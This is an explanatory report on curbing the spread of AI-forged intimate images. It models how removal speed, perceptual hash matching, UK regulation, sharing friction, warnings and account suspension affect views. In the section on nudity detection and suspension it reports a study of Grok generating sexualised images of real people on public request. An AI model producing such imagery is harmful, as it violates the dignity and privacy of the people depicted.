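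That is probably too favourable to fast removal. The person who made the forgery has a copy from the start, and the people most eager to spread it may be among the first to see it. Faster removal prevents 50% of the views if it doesn't affect m at all, and 83% if it lowers m in proportion. The true figure is probably between the two.

Late reporting also weakens matching, because h is zero until someone adds the picture's hash to the list. If the woman depicted learns of a picture after three days, people can re-upload it freely until then, and the platform has to search for those copies afterwards.

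### Duplicates on X

In the pretest for their 2024 audit of X, Qiwei and colleagues found that reporting one copy of a picture left its duplicate online. X also left duplicates online in the main experiment. It hosted ten copies of each forged nude and removed only those the researchers had reported as copyright violations. X had received reports about the other copies too, but they stayed up for at least another week and a half, until the monitoring ended.

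A copyright complaint identifies a particular post, so X may have seen no reason to look for other copies. In 2024, a woman with ten copies of her picture on X would have had to report all ten, and h for new copies was probably close to zero. Since May 2026, US law has required X to remove identical copies, which gives it a reason to look for them.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook published unusually full counts of what followed, first in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and then in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen).

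| What Facebook counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Views during the live broadcast | Fewer than 200 |
| Views of the original before removal | About 4,000 |
| Copies blocked at upload in the first 24 hours | More than 1.2 million |
| Copies removed after they appeared | About 300,000 |
| Visually distinct variants | More than 800 |

The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and Facebook removed the original within minutes of hearing from the police. By then, an 8chan user had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Many later copies showed the same bookmarks toolbar as that copy, so Rosen believes the video spread more widely from there.

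Removing the original quickly therefore did little to limit total views. Facebook didn't publish how often the 300,000 copies that got through were viewed, but at only ten views each, they would have had 3 million together, 750 times as many as the original.

By these counts, matching and other automatic detection blocked about 80% of the copies Facebook found. The share of all copies was lower, because Facebook missed some, and nobody can count those. If it missed another 300,000, for example, it blocked only two-thirds. Repeated attempts may also inflate the number blocked, since one person who tries five times adds five blocked copies. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* later documented copies on Facebook, even though the company knew which video to look for.

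Variants caused most of the difficulty. Some people edited the video to defeat detection. Many others changed it unintentionally by recording their screens or filming a television, and news websites made their own cuts. Facebook responded by adding software that recognised the soundtrack. Sonderby reports that Facebook also shared more than 800 distinct versions through the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members exchange hashes of terrorist material. Other members could then recognise versions they had never seen on their own services.

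These figures don't measure m, because many uploaders took the video from television or other websites instead of from an earlier copy on Facebook. The case also differs from most cases of intimate imagery, because millions of people learned of the video from the news, and some posted it to condemn the killer. A private person's forged picture will rarely attract that many re-uploads. But one saved copy was enough to start the video's wider circulation, and the same can happen to a picture in a school group chat that only 30 people have seen.

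Deciding what to remove was also easier for Facebook because it banned every copy of the video, even in news reports, so a match was enough to justify removal. A matching intimate image should usually be removed too, but only if the person depicted never agreed to share the image on the list.

### How a perceptual hash works

The simplest way to recognise a copy is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are codes computed from the exact contents of a file. Two identical files have the same code, but saving a picture in another format produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash is computed from what the picture looks like, so small changes to the file leave most of the code intact.

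Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the public release of PDQ, the perceptual hash that the company used for photographs. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software for programmers, sets out its steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Discard the colours and keep only the brightness of each pixel.
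3. Blur the result and reduce it to 64 × 64, which removes fine detail.
4. Describe this small grid as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture, and keep the strengths of the 256 broadest patterns. The mathematical tool for this step is the discrete cosine transform.
5. Find the median of the 256 strengths. Write 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each of the others.

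The result is a code of 256 ones and zeros that survives compression. For example, a picture with only four patterns, whose strengths are 9, −2, 4 and 1, has a median strength of 2.5, so its code is 1010. If compression changes the strengths to 8, −1, 4 and 2, the median becomes 3 but the code is still 1010.

The software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their codes differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, 1010 and 1001 differ in the last two positions, so their distance is 2. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, and PDQ's developers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match.

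If the codes of unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, a distance as low as 30 would almost never occur by chance, because the standard deviation would be 8 and 30 is more than twelve standard deviations below the average. But pictures of the same kind resemble one another. Dalins and colleagues found signs of this in their own collection, citing passport photographs as an example because they all show a head and shoulders against a plain background. Nude selfies may have similarly repetitive compositions, which would lead to more false matches among them than among pictures in general.

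A hash list also spares moderators and victims from handling the pictures, because a platform can check an upload against the hashes without holding the originals.

### Missed copies and false matches

Dalins and colleagues, of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images of child sexual abuse from ten police investigations. They altered copies of each image and compared their codes with the original's. When they changed only the file format, 99.96% of copies matched, and almost 95% had exactly the same code as the original. Copies shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side nearly always matched too.

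PDQ did much worse on copies whose visible content had changed. It missed just over half of the copies with one kind of alteration. Catching some other kinds would have required a threshold of nearly 60, about twice the usual one, which the researchers warn would produce more false matches. They describe PDQ as a robust tool for pictures that nobody has altered to avoid detection.

More recent methods use neural networks trained to recognise copies. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested such methods alongside PDQ and other perceptual hashes on about 100,000 public images. When set to allow at most one false match in ten million comparisons, the best methods detected up to 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one whose licence freely permits commercial use detected 65.0%.

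A matching setting that works for a small list of hashes can be unusable for a large one, because a platform compares every upload with every hash on its list. At one error per ten million comparisons, a list of 2 million hashes would produce an average of 0.2 false matches per upload, so the platform might wrongly flag nearly one harmless picture in five. To prevent this, it would have to make matching far stricter, and would then miss more copies. The real problem is probably smaller, because Kazempourradi and colleagues found that most false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue.

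Engineers describe the trade-off with two percentages. Recall is the share of copies that the software catches, and precision is the share of its matches that are correct. Suppose people try to upload 1,000 copies of known intimate images to one platform:

| Setting | Copies caught | Harmless pictures flagged | Recall | Precision | Total views if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 10 | 70% | 99% | 1.32V |
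| Loose | 900 | 900 | 90% | 50% | 1.09V |

The looser setting reduces total views by a further 17%, but it also wrongly flags 890 more pictures. A platform that deletes every match automatically might reasonably choose the strict setting, while one with enough moderators to check the matches could choose the looser one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human checks when the stakes are high, since two different images can occasionally share a hash.

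Neither test gives the value of h for synthetic intimate imagery, because h depends on how many people alter the picture before re-uploading it, which neither study measured. Dalins and colleagues applied each alteration to every image, and the benchmark also used copies that researchers had altered. Real re-uploaders may mostly post the file as they received it, perhaps in another size or format, in which case PDQ would catch nearly all the copies.

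### StopNCII and NCMEC's Take It Down

Victims can add a picture to a shared hash list without showing it to anyone. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, computes the hash on the victim's own phone or computer, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with the pictures on their services. If they find a match and confirm that it breaks their rules, they can remove the picture or block the upload.

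People had used StopNCII.org in more than 785,000 cases by late 2025, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. The number of images it protected had risen by 97% since 2024. Its 17 participants included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, Bing, OnlyFans and the pornography company Aylo.

People under 18 can use Take It Down, a similar service that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs in the United States. It is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act. NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* counts more than 130,000 submissions and 273,000 hashes that year, or about two hashes per submission.

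Both organisations accept synthetic and authentic images in principle, but their design suits authentic ones better. A woman who once sent a nude selfie to a partner probably still has the file, and can hash it as soon as he threatens to publish it. If every platform he might use already has the hash, matching can stop even the first upload. A victim of a synthetic image usually doesn't have the file until somebody posts it or sends it to her. By then the first upload has been gathering views, and she must save a copy to hash it, even if she can't bear to look at it.

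Platforms can fill part of this gap themselves. In SWGfL's announcement, Meta's head of women's safety said the company would soon share hashes of non-consensual images it had already removed from its own apps. Reddit could then block a picture reported on Instagram even if the person depicted has never heard of StopNCII.

The number of hashes is a poor measure of how many views the scheme prevents, because some pictures on the list may never have appeared online. Counts of matches would be more useful. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports that the company had acted on 268,899 images by the end of August 2024, in a pilot that used StopNCII's hashes to keep pictures out of Bing's image search results. At the growth rate SWGfL reports, the list held roughly a million images at the end of that year, so a fairly small list produced a substantial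 number of matches.

Even this count can't show what share of copies Bing caught. One hash may have matched hundreds of copies on different websites and others none. Microsoft didn't say how many copies it missed, how many matches were wrong or how often people had seen the pictures before Bing caught them.

Microsoft has since extended the scheme to services where people store and send files. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (May 2026) says the company now uses validated StopNCII hashes in the free version of Teams, in OneDrive and on Xbox. Moderators still review cases that users report, and users can appeal.

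### What the UK now expects of platforms

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, decided in May 2026 to recommend hash matching for services where intimate image abuse is a particular risk, and the measure took effect on 30 September. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom aims for platforms to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Hash matching isn't mandatory, but according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, platforms without it must be able to show that their other systems work.

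Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which the government laid before Parliament in June, covers services on which users can share pictures or videos. The measure applies to services at high risk of intimate image abuse that are mainly for pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It therefore includes small pornography sites, which are among the places where pictures tend to stay up longest. It also applies to large services at medium risk.

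A platform must check pictures already on its service within a reasonable time, a check that would have caught the duplicates in the pretest on X. It must check new uploads before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. It should use perceptual hashes for images, but for videos it may use cryptographic hashes, which recognise only exact copies, if its hash list doesn't support anything better. When it learns of an abusive image missing from its list, it should take reasonable steps to add the hash.

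The rules distinguish verified hashes, for which someone has confirmed that the picture is abusive, from unverified ones. A hash that a victim makes on her own phone normally starts out unverified, because nobody else has checked the picture. Without a check, someone could submit a hash of a politician's campaign photograph and have platforms remove it everywhere. A platform must therefore review the first picture that matches an unverified hash. It may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in its system.

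A matched picture may stay visible while it waits for human review. If a copy gains views like an ordinary tweet and waits an hour for a moderator, it gets 45% of its first day's views in that hour, so it counts as only partly blocked. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review when a platform tunes its software for recall or uses unverified hashes, but allows less when the software is reliable and waiting would harm the victim. A platform could avoid much of the conflict between human review and fast removal by hiding a matched picture until a moderator has seen it.

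Ofcom sets no minimum for precision or recall. Each platform must choose its own balance between the two, keep a record of its reasons and review the results at least every six months. The records could eventually provide the best evidence of how well matching works on real intimate images, but the measure doesn't require platforms to publish them.

Enforcement has only just begun. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), last updated on 26 October, reports investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography services and contact with 25 high-risk services. Several of these 25 were adopting StopNCII's hashes. Several others had blocked UK visitors, which makes the pictures harder to see in the UK but leaves them available elsewhere.

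STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* reports that an Ofcom official told ITV News victims would now need to report an image only once. In the same article, a woman who works with survivors said that many still feel they have to trawl the internet for pictures of themselves, and that the responsibility should lie with the sites. A single report can cover every copy of a picture on the platforms that use its hash, but not other pictures of the victim or copies on other websites, and the victim still has to find the first copy.

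### Copies and pictures that matching can't reach

The value of h in the formula depends on where people re-upload a picture as well as on how accurately the software recognises it. If half of all re-uploads go to platforms that use matching, and the software there catches 90% of them, matching blocks 45% of re-uploads. With an m of 0.8, the total is then 1.79V. Raising accuracy to 99% would lower the total only to 1.68V. If more platforms used matching, so that three-quarters of re-uploads were checked, the total would fall to 1.35V with accuracy still at 90%. The gain would be smaller if people whose uploads fail post the picture on another site.

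Private messages are one large gap in hash matching. The UK measure applies only to content shared publicly. In end-to-end encrypted chats, the company can't see the images on its servers, so it can't compare them with a hash list there. Indicator notes that much synthetic intimate imagery circulates in private groups and disappearing messages, which victims can't see either. If the share of re-uploads in private channels were the same as the share of images there in the Revenge Porn Helpline's records, matching on every public site would still leave about a fifth of re-uploads unchecked.

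Some websites will also refuse to take part, particularly those whose visitors come for non-consensual pictures. StopNCII can send them a hash but cannot make them use it. Participating platforms can catch more re-uploads by adding hashes of altered versions, as Facebook did with variants of the Christchurch video, but somebody has to find each version first.

A list of hashes cannot block newly generated images. A new forged nude of the same woman, made from the same yearbook portrait, is a different picture with a different hash. If a harasser makes 20 such pictures and each has an m of 0.8, the pictures receive 100V in total without matching and about 22V when matching blocks 90% of re-uploads. Even perfect matching would leave 20V, the views of the 20 first uploads. The victim would also have to find and submit all 20 pictures.

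An abuser usually has a limited number of authentic pictures, so a hash list can eventually cover them all. But someone with a nudifier app can make a new picture within minutes of a removal. How many views each new picture gets depends on how quickly the platform finds and removes the first upload, and on how far it can spread before then.

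## Can slower sharing or account suspension limit exposure before an image is removed?

Slower sharing can greatly reduce exposure, but only if it starts before or soon after the first views. In the Hawkes model with the climate example's values, a 12-hour review prevents 33% of posts. Halving resharing during those 12 hours raises this to 64%, while shortening the review to 6 hours raises it only to 37%. If the review starts a day after posting, neither change makes much difference. Suspending the account that posted an image mainly prevents later uploads by the same person.

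| Measure | What the platform does | Quantity that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Adds a warning, a pause or a limit before someone shares | The reproduction number (n*), or the speed of resharing |
| Reduced distribution | Shows the post to fewer people | Views per post, and through them n* |
| Hiding during review | Makes a reported picture invisible until a moderator decides | The effective moderation delay, which ends at the report |
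| Account suspension | Stops a user from posting | The number of future uploads |

Friction that slows people down without changing their minds about sharing achieves little. If the platform removes each copy after an hour, a pause that delays every reshare by ten minutes reduces the number of posts in the climate example by only about 2%. A warning that persuades some people not to share at all is much more useful.

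Friction also does less harm than the other measures when it is applied by mistake. A platform can show a warning before anyone shares a nude picture, without knowing whether the person depicted consented. If she did, the warning delays the sharer by only a few seconds.

### A model of several measures together

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, compared removal, reduced spread, warnings and bans in a single model. They identified 430 false or misleading stories in 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election. From these stories, they kept 454 bursts of rapid sharing that their model could reproduce, which contained about 10.5 million posts.

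The model moves forward in steps of five minutes and has three rules:

- New attention, x, is the logarithm of the total number of followers of everyone who posted in the last step.
- Virality, v, is x plus whatever remains of the previous step's virality. The remaining share shrinks as the burst gets older.
- The expected number of posts in the next step is e^(α + βv), where α sets the background rate of posting and β sets how strongly virality leads to new posts.

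Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated these quantities separately for each burst, then simulated all the bursts 500 times with and without each measure. Without any measure, the simulations produced a median of 10.8 million posts, close to the real total. This suggests that the model fits the data well, but the researchers had used the same bursts to set its values, and they had no experiment in which Twitter applied the measures.

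| Measure | How it enters the model | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing everything on the topic after 4 hours | Posting stops | 56% |
| Reduced spread after 4 hours | v is 10% lower | 45% |
| Warnings that reduce sharing by 10% | Every account has 10% fewer followers | 26% |
| Warnings that reduce sharing by 20% | Every account has 20% fewer followers | 40% |
| Banning verified accounts after three misleading stories | Those accounts disappear | 13% |
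| Modest combination | See below | 53% |
| Stronger combination | See below | 63% |

The modest combination reduces the virality of 5% of content by 10% after two hours and removes a fifth of that content after four hours. It also includes warnings with a 10% effect, keeps existing bans in place, and bans accounts after three misleading stories if they are verified or have more than 100,000 followers. The stronger version doubles the effect of warnings, reduces the virality of 10% of content by 20%, acts twice as fast, and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000. In the modest version, reduced spread and removal affect only 5% of bursts, so they can prevent no more than about 5% of posts on average, and warnings and bans must account for most of the benefit.

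The 45% for reduced spread is high for a 10% change because v is in an exponent. If βv is 5, for example, lowering v by 10% reduces the expected number of posts in the next step by 39%. A platform that shows a picture to 10% fewer people should therefore not expect 45% fewer posts. The 26% for warnings is a better guide, because the model represents a warning by shrinking each account's audience, as reduced distribution does.

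The estimates for bans are less certain. For 1,504 accounts that were no longer available by late January 2021, the paper reports a 30% reduction with an uncertainty range of 10–23%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Banning accounts by follower count had a pronounced effect only when the threshold was lowered to about 10,000 followers, which would have required Twitter to remove a very large number of accounts.

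Combining measures is attractive against misinformation partly because a platform can rarely justify removing a misleading claim outright. Removing synthetic intimate imagery is easy to justify, but the images are hard to find, so the measures most worth borrowing are those that work before the platform has identified an image.

### People who share on purpose

The model's warnings represent accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether something is true. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence that such prompts improve people's ability to recognise false information by 10–20%. The method fails for intimate imagery because it assumes that people share falsehoods by mistake. Someone who forwards a forged nude may know it is forged, or may have made it, and the image can humiliate the woman depicted even if nobody believes it.

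A reminder about accuracy addresses none of the motives that *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) lists from earlier research. These include money, curiosity, power, revenge and the wish to demean or silence the victim.

Accuracy prompts may not work well even on harmless deepfakes. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, ran a survey experiment with 525 people in Colombia. Asking them at the start to judge a headline's accuracy made them less willing to share fake news, but had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to share an AI-generated video. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, and it measured intentions to share, not actual sharing.

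*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) simulates a form of friction that blocks a chosen fraction of agents' attempts to reshare, whatever the post contains and whether or not it is true. The simulation uses an earlier version of the program that Truong and colleagues used to study removal delays.

Friction alone reduced the number of posts but left their average quality unchanged, because it stopped good and bad posts alike. Quality improved only when agents also learned from the prompts to choose better posts. Blocking 10% of reshares was then enough to improve quality, and with perfect learning it raised the average by more than a third. More friction did not raise quality further, because it also stopped agents from sharing the good posts they had learned to recognise.

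Friction can help the woman in a forged picture by reducing reshares, even if the people it stops learn nothing. Jahn and colleagues reasonably find friction disappointing when it doesn't teach users anything, but they are concerned with misinformation, where the average quality of posts matters more than it does to her.

Jahn and colleagues proposed but did not run a field experiment in which users would answer a short quiz about the platform's rules before sharing. They gave a mixed assessment of what platforms had already tried. Twitter had limited success when it tried to make users add a comment before resharing. WhatsApp limited forwarding to five contacts at a time, which slows mass forwarding but does little to protect a pupil whose classmates share one large group chat. Platforms published too little about these trials for outsiders to judge them properly.

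*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested three kinds of prompt in an online experiment on people who had just chosen to share disinformation. After the prompt, 66–78% still shared it. The apparent reduction of 22–34% probably overstates the prompts' effect, because everyone had already chosen to share, so any change of mind was counted as an effect of the prompt, whatever the reason.

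### Warnings about sexual images

The closest field experiment concerns men who were considering trading a sexual picture of a woman. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) placed advertisements on a men's fitness website they had set up for research, offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. They randomly divided the 528 people who clicked into three groups. One group went straight to the fake pornography site, while the other two first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

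| What people saw first | People | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 60% |
| Text warning | 177 | 43% |
| Text warning with an animation of an arrest | 249 | 38% |

The warnings reduced attempts by 28% and 37%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, which makes the result more convincing than a survey about intentions. The result also suggests that a warning can deter people who act deliberately if it concerns their own legal risk.

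However, nobody in the experiment uploaded a picture, and some visitors may have wanted only the free pornography. The warning also mentioned only images of minors. Prichard and colleagues think a message about the laws on intimate images of adults might deter adults more effectively, but they did not test one.

Instagram's nudity protection, a warning applied to real nude images, blurs suspected nudes for the recipient of a direct message and asks people to think twice before forwarding them. It is on by default for teenagers. Software on the user's own device checks the pictures, according to Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024). The same approach could work in encrypted chats, where a company can't compare pictures with a hash list on its servers.

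Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) reports that in May 2025, people decided against forwarding about 45% of the time after seeing the warning. In June, more than 40% of the blurred images that people received stayed blurred. The first figure relates to friction in sharing and the second to views per copy, since a recipient who leaves an image blurred has not really seen it.

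If the warning caused the whole 45% reduction, it would lower an n* of 0.75 to about 0.41 and the expected number of posts from 4 to 1.7, even without removal. But Meta did not report how many people gave up on forwarding when they saw no warning. Some would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have sent the picture through another app. The figures also include both consensual and abusive images. A reduction of about a third, as in the fitness-website experiment, is a more cautious assumption.

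Warnings can also target people who search for pictures. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Nagaraj Rao and Thakur examine designs for messages to people looking for non-consensual intimate images, including synthetic ones. Buckley, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) used evidence from actual searches to study a change in the message that Google shows to people looking for child abuse material. The new message, about the repercussions and where to get therapy, reduced subsequent searches by 3.8 percentage points more than the old one, which focused on reporting. This comparison doesn't show how much either message reduced searches compared with no message.

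### Halving resharing or halving the review

Suppose a moderator needs 12 hours to review a suspected forgery. The platform can either halve resharing while the picture waits, or hire more moderators and finish in six hours. In the Hawkes model with the climate example's values, a post causes 0.628 further posts in its first 12 hours and 0.605 in its first six. The expected number of posts is therefore:

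- 1/(1 − 0.628) = 2.69 with a 12-hour review
- 1/(1 − 0.605) = 2.53 with a 6-hour review
- 1/(1 − 0.314) = 1.46 with a 12-hour review and half as much resharing

Friction works better because it applies during the first few minutes, when most resharing happens. It can apply that early only if review begins as soon as the image appears, for instance because a detector has flagged it. The table also includes cases in which review begins with a later report, assuming that every copy is reported the same length of time after it appears. Without removal, the expected number is 4.

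| What the platform does | Flagged on upload | Reported after 1 hour | Reported after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour review | 2.69 | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| 6-hour review | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.88 |
| 12-hour review, resharing halved | 1.46 | 2.37 | 2.88 |
| Picture hidden during review | 1.00 | 2.10 | 2.84 |

Once a day has passed, even hiding the picture immediately prevents only 3% of the posts that a 12-hour review would allow. For friction to limit exposure, a platform must therefore apply it to all suspected nudes from the start, as Instagram does in direct messages, instead of waiting for a complaint.

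The result also depends on how much of the audience comes from resharing. With an n* of 0.75 and a picture flagged on upload, halving resharing reduces total views by 69%, compared with 49% for the shorter review. If hardly anyone reshares the picture and n* is 0.1, each option reduces views by about 21%. Friction on resharing doesn't reduce views of the original post.

Reduced distribution affects those people too. If the platform shows each copy to half as many people from the start, and resharing also halves, total views fall by 85% with a 12-hour review. Resharing might fall by less than half, though. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that removed personalisation from users' feeds. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content shared only about 7% fewer toxic posts for each 10% reduction in the toxic posts they saw. Applying that ratio changes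 the fall in total views only slightly, from 85% to 82%.

The people most eager to share can also work around reduced distribution. Jahn and colleagues cite research on Facebook's practice of showing fewer posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. Engagement fell at first, but the accounts could make up for it by posting more and gaining followers. They could also lift the restriction by deleting the flagged posts. A rule for intimate imagery would need to keep counting a violation after the user deletes the picture.

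### Hiding pictures without rewarding false reports

Harlan and colleagues propose hiding a picture as soon as someone reports it, but this would let anyone silence a photographer, a campaigner or a rival by filing a false report. The harm would be greatest for new posts. If a harmless picture gains views like an ordinary tweet and the platform hides it an hour after posting, it misses about 44% of its first day's views if it stays hidden for 12 hours, and about 12% if the platform restores it after one.

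Human review does not always correct such mistakes. Meta removed two posts from India and Brazil as "creepshots", or sexualised pictures taken without the subject's knowledge. The users appealed without success, and Meta restored the posts only after the Oversight Board, which reviews some of its moderation decisions, chose the cases. The Board found that neither post broke the rules, because one raised awareness of a problem and the other fell under an exception for bodies visible only in outline.

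Platforms could limit abuse by giving more weight to reporters who have been right before. Truong and colleagues recommend working more closely with trusted flaggers, people or organisations that report illegal or rule-breaking content, and reserving their limited time for the most urgent cases. A platform could hide a picture immediately when a recognised victims' helpline reports it. But if victims had to go through a helpline, its opening hours would add to the delay.

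Victims who report directly therefore also need a fast route. For uncertain cases, Truong and colleagues suggest reducing a post's visibility until the platform finishes its assessment, which does less damage if the report is false. A platform could go further and hide the picture if the person reporting it declares that it shows her and software detects nudity. The nudity check would prevent a false report against a campaign poster from having any immediate effect.

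The nudity test would miss many forgeries, however. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied public requests to Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and confirmed 1,526 in which Grok produced sexualised imagery of a real person. Only 42% of these involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body, while 54% involved a sexualised outfit, and some did both. Fontana and colleagues warn that looking only for nudity would overlook much of the abuse. Any warning that appears only when software detects a nude has the same weakness.

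A platform can limit the damage from false reports by reviewing automatically hidden pictures first and restoring harmless ones quickly. It could also refuse to hide a restored picture again without a new review, and stop automatically hiding pictures reported by people who repeatedly file false reports. None of these studies tested such a system on intimate imagery, so the number of false reports it would attract is unknown. The case for it is strongest in the first hours after posting, when a decision, right or wrong, affects the most views.

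### Suspending the people who upload

Suspension prevents many uploads only if the same people upload repeatedly. In the sample of Grok requests, 839 users made 1,526 requests. The 170 users who appeared more than once made 56% of the requests. Nine users made 20%, or about 34 requests each.

If X had suspended every user after their first case and none had returned, it would have prevented 687 of the cases, or 45%. Suspending only the nine most active users after their third case would have prevented about 19%. These estimates are rough because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations. Some users with one case in the sample probably had others outside it, so suspension after the first case might have prevented a larger share. In 57 cases, users claimed to be the person in the picture, and some of those requests may have been consensual.

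Repeat uploading may be more common on sites devoted to sexual content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that 12,151 contributors made 104,418 posts in one site's section for fakes and deepfakes, an average of nearly nine each. On MrDeepFakes, a large deepfake site that closed in May 2025, 1,880 contributors averaged about 26 posts each. These averages don't show whether a few people made most of the posts, but most posts on both sites must have come from people who had posted before.

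X's written rules are much stricter than the enforcement researchers observed. In 2024, X promised to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity. In the test by Qiwei and colleagues, X temporarily suspended all five accounts reported for copyright violations and emailed them about the complaint. It neither suspended nor contacted the five accounts reported for non-consensual nudity, so they could keep posting.

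The benefit of suspension also depends on how quickly the person returns. Suppose someone uploads at a steady rate, the platform suspends each account after T days, and the person opens a new one after R days away. Suspension then prevents this share of uploads:

R/(T + R)

If a platform takes six days to suspend someone and they return after two, suspension prevents 25% of their activity. Acting within one day raises that to 67% if they still return after two. If the platform still takes six days but keeps them away for 30, the figure is 83%. A slow platform can therefore make up for some of its delay by making it harder for suspended people to return.

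None of these studies measured how soon suspended uploaders of intimate imagery returned. Opening an account appears to be easy, since Qiwei and colleagues created ten within three days and began posting nudes soon afterwards. Returning may cost more on Grok, because X had restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers before Fontana and colleagues collected their data.

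Platforms can also look for a person's other accounts. In 2025, Meta reported removing nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts that had left sexualised comments on adult-run accounts featuring children or requested sexual images from them. It then removed another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to the ones it had removed. Meta did not explain what counted as a link, so these may not all have been duplicates. It also shared information about the accounts with other companies through the industry programme Lantern, which could help another platform recognise someone who moves there after a suspension.

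Researchers can learn little from public records about whether these measures work. The EU's database of moderation decisions does not link decisions about the same account. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add such links in a form that protects privacy, which would let researchers count repeat offenders and compare their uploads before and after a suspension.

Anonymous forums have even fewer lasting accounts to suspend. On 4chan, where users request and share forged nudes, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not count contributors because posts are not tied to a lasting identity. They found no evidence of removals on 4chan or the two other sites they studied. An operator who leaves the images up is unlikely to suspend the people who supply them.

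## Does closing a site or restricting an image generator reduce the total?

Restricting a generator can sharply reduce the number of new images, at least on the platform where people used it. After X limited Grok's image tools in January 2026, the share of its pictures showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to less than a tenth. The evidence that closing a site reduces the total is weaker. After MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025, new posts on three other sites mostly held steady or increased.

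Closing a site or restricting an image generator is meant to reduce the number of images people post, while faster removal reduces the views each image gets. The number posted matters most when people post images faster than moderators can review them.

### When moderators can't keep up

Suppose a platform's moderators can review 1,000 reported images an hour. If 900 arrive each hour, they keep up. If 1,200 arrive, the backlog grows by 200 an hour, and each new report waits longer than the one before:

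wait for a new report = hours of overload × (arrivals − capacity)/capacity

The last column below assumes that someone reports each image as soon as it appears, and that the image gains views like an ordinary tweet.

| Time since the overload began | Backlog | Wait for a new report | First-day views before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | 12 minutes | 22% |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 4.8 hours | 72% |
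| 5 days | 24,000 | 24 hours | 100% |

With 10% more moderators, the wait would still reach 24 hours, but on day 11 instead of day 5. Cutting incoming reports by a quarter, to 900 an hour, would clear the backlog of 24,000 reports in ten days.

Receiving fewer pictures also helps a platform whose moderators are keeping up with new ones. If each picture gets the same number of views before removal, halving the number of pictures halves total views. On an overloaded platform, it cuts total views by more than half, because moderators also remove the remaining pictures sooner.

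Ding and colleagues compare current efforts against synthetic intimate imagery to whack-a-mole, in which one image, model or app comes down and another soon replaces it. They identify 11 kinds of technology that contribute to the problem, including training datasets, app stores, search engines and payment processors. Intervening at any of these points could in principle reduce the number of new images, but people may switch to a substitute.

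### The closure of MrDeepfakes

After Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, many of its members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

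The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes announced that it was closing because a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether the two events together reduced posting elsewhere. They collected 48 weeks of data, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, from 4chan and two other sites. They call these sites Website A and Website B because naming them could send them visitors.

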